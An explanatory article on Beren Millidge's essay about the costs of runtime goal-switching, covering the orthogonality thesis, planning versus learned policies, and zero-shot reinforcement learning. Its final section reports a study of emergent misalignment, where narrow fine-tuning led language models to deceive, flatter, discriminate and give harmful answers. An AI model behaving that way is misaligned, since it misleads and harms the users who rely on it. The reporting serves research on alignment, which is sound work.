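# Beren Millidge's essay "Orthogonality is expensive" and the replies to it

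## The essay and the thesis it discusses

*Orthogonality is expensive* is a short essay from March 2023 by Beren Millidge, a researcher in neuroscience and machine learning, about how an artificial agent's goals relate to its intelligence. Millidge argues that an agent able to switch between arbitrary goals while it runs needs more computation and memory and is less specialized. He concludes that nobody should expect learned systems to keep goals and intelligence cleanly apart. The title refers to the orthogonality thesis, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom set out in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). Readers disagreed from the start about whether Millidge's argument bears on that thesis.

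### The orthogonality thesis

Two axes of a graph are orthogonal when they are at right angles, so a point's position on one doesn't limit its position on the other. Bostrom puts intelligence on one axis and final goals on the other. A final goal is something an agent pursues for its own sake, not as a means to something else. He holds that "more or less any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with more ...".

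Bostrom uses "intelligence" narrowly, to mean skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends, whether or not those ends are wise or decent. He avoids the word "rationality" because some philosophers build a judgment about ends into it. Derek Parfit, for example, imagined a man who cares about his future pain unless it will fall on a Tuesday, and argued that this preference is irrational. Bostrom takes no side on that, but the man could still be a superb planner and so count as intelligent in the narrow sense.

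Bostrom meant the thesis to counter the comforting inference that a sufficiently clever machine would work out what is right and then do it. He traces the mistake to our habit of judging all minds by human ones. The philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill had nearly identical brains and are close neighbors in the space of all possible minds, though they seem to us about as different as two minds can be. Even an alien would presumably have evolved, and so would probably have motives related to food, injury or offspring. An artificial mind need have none of these, and its only final goal could be to count the grains of sand on Boracay. Bostrom's argument also allows that moral truths may exist and that anyone who fully grasps them feels moved to act on them, because a machine could plan extremely well while lacking whatever faculty is needed to grasp them.

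Bostrom attaches some weak constraints to the thesis. A very unintelligent system might have no room to store a very complex goal, and a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. He adds in a footnote that the thesis is about what is possible and does not imply that engineers would find it easy to give a superintelligent agent some chosen goal. Separately from the thesis, he thinks that an AI with a simple goal such as counting sand would be easier to create than one with human-like values.

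The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky gives the claim a weak and a strong form in *Orthogonality Thesis*, an article that he and others edited for the wiki Arbital. Both rest on a thought experiment in which aliens credibly offer a million dollars' worth of new wealth for every paperclip that humans make. People would have no special intellectual trouble with this. They would ask how many paperclips a given course of action would yield, and look for one that yields a great many. They would also remember to grow food and eat it, since starving people make few paperclips. These are all questions of fact, which people can answer without valuing paperclips for their own sake.

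The weak form is only the claim that, because the goal is tractable, some possible agent makes paperclips unpaid, as its final goal. The strong form adds that this agent need not be "twisted or complicated or inefficient". Any difficulty it faces comes from working out which actions lead to many paperclips, and pursuing paperclips for their own sake adds none. According to Yudkowsky, the strong form would be false if an agent could keep paperclips as its final goal only through a defect that stopped it from noticing how pointless they are and also made it worse at thinking. A mind without that defect that made paperclips for pay would then outperform it. The weak form could still be true in that case.

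Both forms exclude goals that no one could achieve, such as making the number of apples on a table even and odd at once. Both also claim only that at least one suitable agent is possible, which allows for any number of unsuitable ones. Yudkowsky mentions AIXI-tl, a theoretical agent whose goals can concern only its own sensory data, such as a reward signal. Nobody could easily rework that design to pursue creating huge diamonds in the outside world, but he does not count this against the thesis, because some other design might do it.

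### The parts of an agent

Millidge describes the thesis differently in the first sentence of *Orthogonality is expensive*, as the view that goals and core intelligence are orthogonal or "can be cleanly factored apart". The second half of that description is about how a single agent is built internally, which Bostrom's definition does not address.

A car's navigation system has the parts Millidge has in mind. Its *world model* is a map with traffic estimates, from which it predicts the time and tolls for each choice of road. Its *reward function* is a rule for scoring those outcomes, for instance that fewer minutes are better. Its *planner* is a search procedure that compares the predicted outcomes and picks the route with the best score. A *policy* maps situations to actions, for instance turning left at a certain junction. The navigation system has to search to work out that turn, whereas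 a commuter who has driven the same way for ten years already has the policy and turns left without thinking about a map.

Let *s* be the present situation and *p* a possible plan. The world model *M* predicts an outcome *M*(*s*, *p*), the reward function *R* scores that outcome, and the planner returns the plan with the largest *R*(*M*(*s*, *p*)). If the outcome is uncertain, the planner uses the average score. Suppose the motorway takes 25 minutes and costs 4 euros in tolls, while the back road takes 40 minutes and is free. If *R* subtracts one point per minute, the motorway scores −25 and the back road −40, so the planner returns the motorway. If the driver then decides that a euro matters as much as five minutes, *R* also subtracts five points per euro. The motorway's score drops to −45 while the back road's stays at −40, so the planner returns the back road.

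Only *R* has changed, while the map and the search are the same. One could also load the map of another city and keep the scoring rule. An agent built this way is a factored agent, meaning that its world model, planner and reward function are separate components and an engineer can swap any of them without changing the others. Millidge finds this arrangement in model-based planning algorithms, which choose actions by simulating their consequences. He adds that people also expected intelligence to work this way before deep learning, the training of large neural networks, came to dominate the field.

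The commuter's habit, by contrast, was formed to save minutes and still leads onto the motorway when tolls begin to matter. The habit doesn't separate knowledge of the roads from dislike of delay. Many systems trained by reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from the rewards its actions earn, resemble the commuter more than the navigation system. Millidge writes that a policy learned for reward function A "may be really bad" after a switch to reward function B. Developers accept this because such policies take much less computation to run. He treats the two cases as ends of a range and places both humans and powerful deep learning systems somewhere between them.

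### Orthogonality in design and at runtime

The current text of *Orthogonality is expensive* distinguishes two meanings of "orthogonality". Orthogonality in design means that people could build an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with roughly the range of human abilities, to optimize for any goal. Orthogonality at runtime means that a single AGI can switch between arbitrary goals while operating. Millidge writes that he is "only really talking about the latter".

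With navigation systems, orthogonality in design would mean that somebody could build a device for any purpose a traveler might have, such as finding the quickest route, avoiding tolls, or crossing as many bridges as possible. Orthogonality at runtime would mean that one device could serve any of these purposes on request. The two claims differ in the order of their quantifiers. The first is that for every goal there is some agent that pursues it, and the second is that there is some agent that pursues whatever goal it is given. The second implies the first, since the owner of the all-purpose device could permanently set it to any one goal. The reverse does not hold, because a shop full of single-purpose devices would satisfy the first claim without containing anything that satisfies the second. So even if runtime orthogonality takes a lot of resources, that doesn't count against orthogonality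 in design, which is what the theses of Bostrom and Yudkowsky are about.

Runtime orthogonality is something an agent can do, whereas factoring is a way of building the agent. Millidge offers perfect factoring as the concrete case of runtime orthogonality, and a planner does have both. But an agent could have one without the other. An experienced taxi driver can serve many goals by habit, driving to almost any destination a passenger names without a separate planner that works out each route afresh. Evidence that factored agents are expensive would therefore not automatically show that every flexible agent is, or vice versa.

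Millidge added the distinction between design and runtime after first publishing the essay. The version he posted on his blog on 19 March 2023 goes straight from the orthogonality thesis to the factored agent without it. He meant to repost the essay on LessWrong, a discussion forum where many people who work on AI risk publish, but another user first posted a link to *Orthogonality is expensive* with a summary. Millidge graciously said he had been "pretty slow in crossposting anyhow". His own LessWrong version was online by 25 June 2023, when a comment elsewhere on the site linked to it.

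That version at first made the distinction in a footnote. A reader objected that design-time orthogonality was the core of the thesis, and that the post had been very confusing until the footnote clarified it. Millidge called this a fair point and moved the footnote into the main text. He also conceded that he needed a better name than "orthogonality" for his idea, and tentatively suggested "well factoredness". That name fits the factored agent better, but he kept "orthogonality" in the title and the argument, and the opening sentence still describes the thesis in terms of factoring.

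The other differences between the two versions are small. Full planning at every step is computationally "prohibitive" in the blog version but only "expensive" in the LessWrong version. The LessWrong version also adds an example of a system trained purely on reward: the original work on deep Q-learning, which trained neural networks to estimate the value of each action.

People often summarize the essay as a claim about which combinations of goals and intelligence take a lot of resources to build, as though Millidge had found that some goals are hard to combine with high intelligence. One commenter under a link to *Orthogonality is expensive* on the Effective Altruism Forum thought he had identified a way the usual argument for catastrophe could fail, because AI performance might turn out to go together with values humans approve of. The user who had posted the link on LessWrong also shared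 a summary written by a language model, which opened with the claim that recent machine learning had "challenged" the orthogonality thesis. The same user's own summary had left the thesis out because, in the user's view, the essay had little to do with it.

Millidge does not claim that some goals go better with intelligence than others. He calls his reward functions only A and B, and his argument would work equally well if they were swapped. The difficulties he describes arise for an agent that must stay ready for goals it does not currently have. In his account, an agent that does only one thing, or a few, is easier to build, and he sets no condition on what those things may be. A machine that made paperclips and never had to do anything else would count as a specialist, and nothing in the essay suggests that it would be harder to build than a specialist in medicine.

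## Why an agent that can take on any goal costs more

Millidge's argument takes up only a few paragraphs of *Orthogonality is expensive* and contains no calculations. Step by step, it goes like this:

1. A stored policy suits only the goal for which the agent learned it, so an agent that can switch between arbitrary goals has to work out its plans while it runs.
2. Working out a plan takes far more computation than following a stored policy.
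3. The agent must also learn and store facts that are useless for its present goal, since some other goal might need them.
4. It must do without shortcuts that suit one goal but not the rest.
5. More generally, being very good at one or a few things is fairly cheap and being good at everything is prohibitively expensive, as the no-free-lunch theorem implies.
6. So full flexibility is neither what people should expect of AI systems nor what they should aim for. Different designs will give up different amounts of it, depending on their constraints.

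*Orthogonality is expensive* treats extra computation, extra knowledge and lost shortcuts as a single disadvantage. The user who linked to the essay on the Effective Altruism Forum listed them separately, which is more useful because an agent can have one of these disadvantages without the others.

### Working out a plan or looking it up

Millidge had already written about the computation in *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization* (2022). Direct optimization means working out the best action afresh in each situation. A chess program that does this searches possible moves and replies some way ahead, then picks the most promising move. It needs only the rules and a great deal of computation. In amortized optimization, developers first collect many situations with good answers and train a neural network to produce the answer from the situation. The training takes a lot of computation,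 but each later answer takes only one pass through the network. Millidge thinks a chess program of this kind would have to train on millions of games.

An agent on a 10 by 10 grid can move up, down, left or right, and its goal is to reach the top right corner in as few moves as possible. With 100 squares and 4 moves, there are 400 pairs of a square and a move. A standard planning method called value iteration starts with a rough guess at each square's distance from the goal, then repeatedly sweeps through all 400 pairs, correcting each square's guess from those of its neighbors. The farthest square is 18 moves away, and each sweep gets the distances right for squares one move farther from the goal, so 18 sweeps, or 7,200 evaluations, are enough. An agent that has stored the resulting policy, with one move for each square, needs a single lookup to choose a move.

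Suppose the agent keeps its goal for *k* decisions and restarts from a random square whenever it reaches the goal. If it plans once and remembers the result, the average computation per decision is 7,200/*k* + 1. This is 7,201 if the goal changes after every decision and 8.2 if the goal lasts for 1,000 decisions.

Millidge compares a learned policy with full planning at every step, which corresponds to *k* = 1. But an agent that can change goals needs a new plan only when its goal changes. On the grid, the ability to switch goals adds very little computation if the agent rarely uses it. Training the specialist also took at least a comparable amount of computation. Millidge's comparison is fairer in a world as large as chess, where no program can store a plan for every position and a direct optimizer has to search again at each move, even if its goal never changes.

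The first premise is also too strong, as the example of the taxi driver showed. On the grid, an agent could store a separate policy for each of the 100 squares that might be its goal, which would take 10,000 entries instead of 100. But if goals are arbitrary, and a goal can be any set of squares that the agent should visit, there are 2^100 possible goals, or about 10^30, and no table could hold a policy for each.

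Like the commuter's habit, a policy learned for one goal can fail on another because it stores the best moves without the reasons for them. A policy for reaching the top right corner moves only up or right. If the goal becomes the bottom left corner, all these moves are wrong, though most would still be right if the goal had shifted by one square. In larger worlds, a new goal can also lead the agent into situations it never met in training. A commenter on *Beren's "Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimisation"*, a summary of Millidge's 2022 essay, pointed out that a learned policy may look like a direct optimizer in familiar conditions and behave quite differently elsewhere.

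Many systems combine the two methods. One of Millidge's examples is AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's program for the board game Go. One trained network narrows the search to promising moves, and another estimates who is winning, so that the search can stop before the end of the game. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024) compared such combinations in chess by Elo rating, the usual scale of playing strength. The network that picks moves in AlphaZero, AlphaGo's successor, was rated 1777 by itself and 2470 with 400 simulated lines of play per move. Under the Elo formula, the version with search would take about 98 percent of the points in a match between them.

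The same researchers also trained a network to play without any search. It was rated 2299 in that tournament and reached grandmaster level against humans in fast online games. To train it, they used the search-based chess engine Stockfish to evaluate about 15 billion moves, which would have taken about 8,864 days, or 24 years, on a single processor. The network's quick answers in effect relied on an enormous amount of direct optimization done in advance, and it was still weaker than the version of Stockfish used to train it, which was rated 2711.

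Hybrids like AlphaZero are only partly factored. Someone who wanted AlphaZero to lose as quickly as possible could still use the rules and the search procedure, but both networks learned from games in which each side was trying to win.

The same choice comes up with chatbots, as a commenter under *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization* observed. Developers often have a reward model, a network that scores answers. They can have the chatbot write many answers and keep the one with the highest score, or train it to write high-scoring answers on the first attempt. Keeping the best of many takes more computation for each question, but developers can change the chatbot's behavior at once by replacing the reward model, whereas the other method would require training the chatbot again.

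### Facts that matter only to other goals

Suppose the grid also has 20 lamps that switch on and off by themselves and don't affect the agent's movements. Each of the 100 positions can occur with any of 2^20 lamp patterns, so the world has about 105 million states. An agent that only wants to reach the corner can ignore the lamps and distinguish 100 states, but it can't ignore them if it might later have to reach the corner while lamp 7 is on.

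*The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2020) supports this premise with a mathematical result. It calls two world models value equivalent if they produce the same updates in value iteration for a given set of policies and a given set of value functions (estimates of how good each state is). A model that is value equivalent to the true one is good enough for planning, even if it is wrong about everything else. As the sets grow, fewer models qualify. In a world with |*S*| states and |*A*| moves, *m* independent policies and *n* independent value functions leave a space of acceptable models with at most |*S*|(|*S*||*A*| − *mn*) dimensions. For the grid without lamps, this is 100(400 − *mn*). With 4 policies, 50 value functions leave up to 20,000 dimensions, while 100 leave none, so only the perfect model qualifies.

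This agrees with Millidge's remark that a fully flexible agent may need all the information there is. An agent with a single goal needs much less. *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) shows that a model can ignore many aspects of the world and still yield an optimal policy for a given reward function. It also interprets MuZero, another DeepMind game-playing program, as learning roughly this kind of model. Although MuZero plans, its world model might lack the facts it would need for a new reward function.

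An agent that must be ready for any goal can also need more experience. *Reward-Free RL is No Harder Than Reward-Aware RL* (Wagenmaker, Chen and colleagues, 2022) compares an agent that knows its reward function while exploring with one that learns it only afterwards. If the agent has to learn about each state separately, the number of samples it needs grows in proportion to |*S*||*A*| when it knows the reward while exploring and to |*S*|²|*A*| when it does not. The two differ by a factor of |*S*|, which would be 100 on the bare grid and about 105 million with the lamps.

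The flexible agent does so badly in these figures because they treat every combination of position and lamps as a separate state that has nothing in common with the others. A single table of what follows from each state and move would have about 419 million rows. But the lamps don't affect one another or the agent's position, so the agent can model them one by one. It needs 400 entries for its own movements and 2 for each lamp, one for the chance that the lamp stays on if it is on now and one for the chance that it comes on if it is off. These 440 entries model the whole world perfectly, and they are only 10 percent more than the 400 that the single-goal agent needs.

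The saving would be smaller if each lamp depended on all the others, but in many systems the parts depend directly on only a few neighbors. *Efficient Solution Algorithms for Factored MDPs* (Guestrin, Koller and colleagues, 2011) gives the example of a computer network in which a machine is more likely to fail if the one next to it has failed. The amount of extra experience also depends on the structure of the world. Wagenmaker and colleagues studied what they call linear worlds, where a limited number of known features determines both the rewards and the chances of what happens next. They found that, in the worst case, an agent that does not know its reward needs no more experience there than one that does, leaving aside factors for the length of an episode.

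Planning can be hard even with a compact world model. *Factored Value Iteration Converges* (2008) points out that the best value function generally can't be split up in the same way as the predictions. On the grid, a goal that involves lamp 7 alone needs only 200 states, while one that depends on the whole pattern of lamps could need all 105 million. Guestrin and colleagues got around this with approximate methods, which they tried on problems with more than 10^40 states. But this difficulty comes from the complicated goal and not from the ability to switch goals, since a specialist that had only that goal from the start would face it too.

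### Shortcuts and the no-free-lunch theorem

A specialist can use tricks that work only for its own goal. On a grid of 100 squares with no walls, an agent that always wants the top right corner can go up until it hits the edge and then go right, without knowing where it is. An agent that might have to reach any square can't do this, but it can compare its own row and column with those of the goal and step toward it. That rule takes only slightly more computation and works for every square, because it exploits the layout of the grid, which stays the same when the goal changes. A flexible agent therefore has to give up only the shortcuts that depend on a particular goal, though Millidge writes as though it had to give up the structure of the problem altogether. How much extra computation this takes will vary from one world to the next.

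For the general claim that specialization is cheap and generality expensive, Millidge relies on the no-free-lunch theorem, which comes from Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*. It is about search. There is a finite set of candidates and a finite set of possible scores, and a problem is a function *f* that assigns a score to every candidate. An algorithm examines candidates one at a time, never the same one twice, and can base each choice on the scores it has seen so far. Let *L*(*f*, *m*, *a*) be the list of scores that algorithm *a* has seen after *m* candidates, and let *c* be any rule that turns such a list into a measure of performance. Then, for any two algorithms *a* and *b*, any *m* up to the number of candidates, and any level of performance *q*,

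Σ δ(*q*, *c*(*L*(*f*, *m*, *a*))) = Σ δ(*q*, *c*(*L*(*f*, *m*, *b*))).

Both sums run over every possible function *f*, and δ is 1 if its two arguments are equal and 0 if they are not. The equation means that the two algorithms reach any given level of performance on exactly the same number of problems. For example, if each of four boxes either holds a prize or is empty, there are 16 possible arrangements. Anyone who opens two boxes will find at least one prize in exactly 12 of them, whichever boxes they choose and even if they choose the second after looking into the first.

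The theorem assumes the full range of problems, including those in which the scores are pure noise. According to Igel and Toussaint's *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, it also holds for a smaller set of equally likely problems if and only if shuffling any problem's scores among the candidates always produces another problem in the set. Realistic sets rarely meet this condition. On the grid, the distance to the goal changes by only one between neighboring squares. Some shuffles would put 0 next to 18, and the result would no longer be a map of distances to any square, so the theorem doesn't apply to the problem of reaching different squares.

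Wolpert and Macready's theorem also measures something other than what Millidge is worried about, because it counts only how many different candidates an algorithm examines and leaves out running time. It also excludes methods that reason about partial solutions to rule out many candidates at once, which an agent with a world model and an explicit reward function may be able to do. And over all possible problems, no algorithm beats blind guessing on average, however much computation it uses, so the theorem implies that generality is impossible, not just that it takes more computation.

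Wolpert and Macready say that no practitioner faces all problems with equal probability. But they add that structure in the problems is no reason to prefer an algorithm unless its designer knows that structure and builds it in. This gives Millidge some support, as does a result in *Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution* (Everitt, Lattimore and Hutter, 2016). When simple problems get more weight than complicated ones, some algorithms do better than others on average, but the advantage is small, and under weak assumptions no computable algorithm does much better than random search.

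Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, are more optimistic about learning from data. They argue that real datasets from very different fields share much simple structure, and that neural networks are biased toward simple patterns. They trained networks designed for images on tables of airline delays and advertising clicks, and found that even these networks were biased toward the correct labels over random ones. Over time, a few general kinds of network have replaced many specialized methods. This is evidence against needing a different learning method for each problem, but weaker evidence about runtime flexibility, because a network trained on airline delays and another trained on photographs are still two specialized networks, even if they have the same design.

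The no-free-lunch theorem therefore gives the essay little support. The argument would be better if it left the theorem out and relied on the extra planning and knowledge an agent needs to take on any goal, and on the shortcuts it loses.

### Goals, tasks and the Pareto frontier

The essay begins with an agent that switches between arbitrary goals, but its discussion of the efficiency of specialists is about an agent that does "one task or a small range of similar tasks", and it ends with generality over everything. A goal determines which outcomes count as good, whereas a task is a piece of work that calls for certain skills. A chess program that could play to win, to draw or to lose would have several goals and still be useless at anything except chess. An agent whose only goal was to make paperclips might have to learn metallurgy, accounting and contract law.

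The lamps were irrelevant because the goal was so narrow, which weakens the premise about useless facts. An agent with an ambitious goal in the real world would find far fewer facts irrelevant, and most of what it learned about factories or people would be just as useful for some other goal. It would already have most of its general knowledge, so making it able to change goals could take only modest additional resources. Millidge's argument is strongest for narrow agents, such as a program that plays one game, and gets weaker as the agent's single goal requires it to be good at more things.

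The essay ends with the *Pareto frontier* between flexibility and efficiency, the set of designs for which any gain in one requires a loss in the other. Its slope is how much efficiency designers must give up for a little more flexibility. According to Millidge, the slope at the level of near-term AGI, together with whichever constraints matter most, will determine whether the world has a single fully general AI, several general systems, or a very large number of highly specialized ones.

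The argument doesn't establish how steep the slope is. On the grid with lamps, it is extremely steep if the agent stores every combination in one table, and gentle if it models each lamp separately. Someone answering comments under *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*, apparently Millidge, admitted that there were no good models yet of how best to divide a fixed amount of computation between direct and amortized optimization, which is only one part of the trade-off.

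Even if we knew the slope, we couldn't predict how many systems there will be from it alone, because it compares a flexible agent with one specialist, and someone with many goals would need many specialists. On the grid, 100 specialists with 100 stored moves each take up 10,000 entries, as many as one agent that stores all 100 policies. A planner would need to store only the 400-entry map, though it would have to compute more. Specialists have the advantage if only a few goals ever come up, or if each answer has to be very fast. When users have many goals that draw on the same knowledge, a general system does better because it has to learn that knowledge only once.

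The number of AI systems also depends mainly on the range of tasks each one can do. One AI could do nearly every kind of work in service of one fixed goal. It would be as general as any system in Millidge's forecast, and it would not need the extra resources required for the ability to switch goals.

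## What theorems and experiments show about the cost

Millidge's essay contains no measurements. Other researchers have proved theorems and run experiments on closely related questions, but none set out to test the essay, and each result bears on only part of its argument.

### What a flexible agent has to know

A theorem supports Millidge's premise that a flexible agent must learn more about the world. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that any agent good enough at a wide range of multi-step goals must have learned an accurate world model, even if nobody built one into it.

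Their agent takes a goal and the history of events and returns an action, so it can switch goals at runtime in Millidge's sense. A goal is a sequence of steps, such as reaching one state and then another, or a choice between several such sequences. Its depth *n* is the number of steps in the longest sequence. The failure rate δ is the largest fraction by which the agent's chance of success may fall short of the best possible agent's. If the best possible agent would achieve a goal with probability 0.8, an agent with δ = 0.25 achieves it with probability at least 0.6. The world must have a finite number of states and fixed rules, and every state must be reachable from every other.

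Let *P* be the true probability that a certain move in a certain state leads to a certain next state, and let *P̂* be the estimate that an observer can work out from the agent's choices alone. For an agent with failure rate δ on all goals up to depth *n*, where *n* is more than 1,

|*P̂* − *P*| ≤ √(2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ))).

With *P* = 0.5 and no failures, the error is at most 0.1 at depth 51 and at most 0.01 at depth 5,001. For an agent that succeeds only a tenth as often as the best possible one, the error is still at most 0.1, but only if the agent maintains that success rate for goals up to depth 501. The bound is weak for rare events: if *P* is 0.01, the error at depth 51 can be as large as 0.02, so the agent may not have learned that the event can happen.

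The proof treats the agent's choices as bets. Suppose the floor of the 10 by 10 grid is slippery, and moving up from a certain square works 70 percent of the time. The observer lets the agent choose between two goals for ten tries at that move: having it work at most *k* times, or having it work more than *k* times. Each goal requires a different first action, so that action shows which goal the agent has chosen. When *k* is 6, the second goal is more likely to be met, with a probability of 0.65. When *k* is 7, the first is more likely, with a probability of 0.62. A perfect agent therefore changes its bet when *k* goes from 6 to 7, and the observer can conclude that the move works about 70 percent of the time.

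By the same reasoning, a taxi driver who can get to any address must in effect know the map, even without ever looking at one. Richens and colleagues conclude that there is no "model-free" path to general agents, meaning no way to train one without it learning how the world works. They also prove a result for agents whose goals all concern the very next moment. Even if such an agent is perfect, its choices put no limits on what the transition probabilities might be. The need for a world model therefore comes from goals that take several steps, not from having many immediate goals.

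This supports Millidge on the knowledge a flexible agent needs, but it makes his contrast between planners and learned policies less sharp, because a policy that serves enough goals also contains a world model. Such a policy might still produce each action in a single pass through a network, and Richens and colleagues say that their theorem doesn't show that the agent uses its model to plan. The model also doesn't have to be a separate part, so the agent could have runtime orthogonality without being factored. The theorem doesn't establish how much memory the model takes up, which depends on the structure of the world, as it did on the grid with the lamps.

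Real agents are rarely competent at every goal, so Richens and colleagues also tested their method on agents that broke the theorem's assumptions. These agents acted in a random world with 20 states and 5 moves, and at every depth, they failed completely at some goals. The observer's average error was still low, and it shrank roughly in proportion to 1/√*n* as the agents learned to handle deeper goals.

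*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose at random and to worlds they can't fully see. For agents that choose at random, the failure rate has to be below one half, because an agent that knew nothing could toss a coin between the two bets and do half as well as the best agent. The bound is also looser. With *P* = 0.5 and no failures, it is about 0.11 at depth 101, compared with 0.07 in the original theorem.

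The extension holds even if every state looks the same to the agent. The goals still refer to the real states, so an agent can achieve one without noticing. There is also no time limit, so an agent that wanders at random will eventually reach every state it needs to. The only decision that matters is the initial bet, and to bet well the agent has to know the odds. Cifuentes points out that the result need not hold if the goals concern only what the agent observes. An agent that cannot tell any states apart could then be perfect while knowing nothing about the states behind its observations. Whether a fully flexible agent needs all the information there is, as Millidge suggests it may, therefore depends on which goals people can give it.

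### One agent for many reward functions

In zero-shot reinforcement learning, developers train an agent without any reward, and it must then act at once on whatever reward function they give it, with no planning or further training. This is close to a direct experiment on runtime orthogonality. *Does Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Exist?* (Touati, Rapin and Ollivier, 2023) compared eleven methods, of which forward-backward representations were the most successful.

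The method calculates how good an action is by multiplying the time the agent will later spend in each state by the reward for being there, then adding up the results. Time in the distant future counts for less. The time spent in each state depends on the world and the agent's policy, but not on the reward, so an agent that has learned where many different policies lead can evaluate those policies for a new reward function.

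A full table of where every policy leads would be enormous, so the method compresses it with two neural networks. The backward network *B* turns each state into a list of *d* numbers. The forward network *F* takes the current state, a possible action and a list of *d* numbers, *z*, that represents a policy, and returns another list of *d* numbers. Multiplying *F*'s output by a state's *B* list, number by number, and adding the products gives roughly the time the agent will spend in that state, relative to how common the state is in the training data.

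Once the agent is given a reward function *r*, it computes *z* as the average of *r*(*s*)*B*(*s*) over the states *s* in its data. In each state *s*, it then takes the action *a* that maximizes the product of *F*(*s*, *a*, *z*) and *z*. This is amortized optimization for a whole family of goals, because the heavy computation is done before anyone chooses a goal.

The compression loses information. On the 10 by 10 grid, a reward function assigns a number to each square, so it takes 100 numbers to describe. If *d* is 50, different reward functions will often produce the same *z* and so the same behavior. Touati and colleagues explain that the agent's policies are then exactly optimal only for a *d*-dimensional family of reward functions, and at best approximately optimal for the rest. Setting *d* to 100 would solve the problem on the grid, but no finite *d* would be enough in a world with continuous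 positions.

Touati and colleagues tested the methods on 13 tasks, such as steering through a maze or making a simulated walker stand, walk, run or flip. They set *d* to 100 in the maze and 50 elsewhere. The agents learned from recorded movements without rewards. For most tasks, they then used 10,000 examples of states and their rewards to compute *z*. For comparison, the researchers trained a separate specialist on each reward function with the same recordings, so the walker's four tasks required four specialists but only one forward-backward agent. The forward-backward agents reached 81 percent of the specialists' performance on average, and 85 percent with the best of three sets of recordings. The next-best method reached 74 percent.

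These are early results, and flexibility probably accounts for some of the missing 15 percent, since *d* was finite. But Jeen (2024), in *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, found that the method also overestimates the value of actions that don't occur in its data. Jeen removed all leftward movements from the recordings of a maze and then asked agents to reach two different targets. The standard forward-backward agent reached neither, whereas a version that Jeen trained to be pessimistic about unfamiliar actions reached both. The pessimistic version still accepts new reward functions in the same way, so at least some of the loss comes from a fault in training that developers can fix without giving up flexibility.

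*A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (Di Ventura, Kleuker and colleagues, 2025) lists more than a dozen zero-shot methods, several of them from 2025 and 2026, and divides their errors into three kinds. Reward error arises when a method can't represent the reward function exactly, and inference error when it can't extract the best policy exactly. Approximation error comes from limited data and computation, which also limit specialists.

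Di Ventura and colleagues could compute all three in a small world of four rooms and 104 squares. Raising *d* reduced the inference error of the forward-backward method but increased its approximation error. The other methods traded off these errors differently, and the total error stayed comparable in size. The paper calls this pattern "no free lunch", but doesn't mean the theorem Millidge relies on. The result suggests that developers can't remove the error that comes with flexibility just by making *z* longer.

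The flexibility a given *z* provides depends heavily on which goals people expect. *Tackling the Zero-Shot RL Loss Directly* (Ollivier, 2025) considers the case in which *z* is a single number. If every goal is to reach one particular state, one number is enough, since each state can have its own, which on the grid could be 1 to 100. But the paper also shows that if the rewards are random, the agent can go anywhere and stay there, and it cares about the distant future almost as much as the present, then the best it can do with one number is to compare the rewards at two states and go to the better one, which on the grid means ignoring the other 98 squares.

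The same *z* can therefore be large enough for 100 goals of one kind and far too small for arbitrary reward functions. This is consistent with Millidge's claim that full flexibility is expensive, but it also makes full flexibility look less useful, since few people would want an agent to pursue a reward function that assigned an unrelated random value to every square. Touati and colleagues expect that large problems will require some prior assumption about the goals. They describe an earlier agent whose designers fed only its position into *B*. It could pursue any reward function that depended on position, without having to predict anything else about the future.

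These experiments compare scores but don't report how much extra computation or memory the flexible agents needed to match the specialists. They show that one agent can take on many goals with a moderate loss of performance, but don't give the slope of Millidge's Pareto frontier.

### Changing a language model's disposition

A prompt gives a chatbot a task at runtime. The chatbot's general dispositions, such as how honest it is, come mostly from training, and developers can change them by *fine-tuning*, or training the model further on a smaller dataset. Fine-tuning is closer to orthogonality in design than at runtime, but it is still relevant to Millidge's conclusion that learned systems won't keep goals and intelligence cleanly separate.

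A model's disposition could be linked to its capability, so that a model with worse intentions would also be worse at its work. Dispositions could also be linked to each other, so that a developer who changed one would change several. Links between dispositions would make models harder to control, but they would not make any goal harder for a capable agent to have.

Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) looked for both in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*. They studied *emergent misalignment*, in which fine-tuning on a narrow task leads to bad behavior elsewhere. In the first known case, researchers trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on insecure code, and it began to give harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned eight models on each of 13 datasets that can cause emergent misalignment. They then tested the models for eight kinds of bad behavior, including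 deception, flattery and discrimination, and left out questions on the subject of the fine-tuning. They measured capability with science questions, school mathematics and instruction-following exercises.

The table shows averages over the 13 datasets. A shift of 0 means the model behaved no worse than before, and a shift of 1 means it behaved as badly as the tests could measure. The other two columns give changes in percentage points.

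| Model | Shift toward bad behavior | Capability | Share of coherent answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 | −6.7 | −23.0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 | −1.7 | −11.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.236 | +1.0 | −26.5 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.220 | +1.3 | −14.2 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.217 | −5.9 | −16.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.197 | +0.6 | −12.9 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 | +0.3 | −0.9 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 | +0.2 | −0.1 |

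Capability hardly changed in six of the eight models. Gemma-3-12B and Gemma-3-4B shifted by almost the same amount, but afterwards Gemma-3-12B did slightly better on the capability tests, while Gemma-3-4B lost nearly six points. So bad behavior doesn't seem to reduce capability by a fixed amount.

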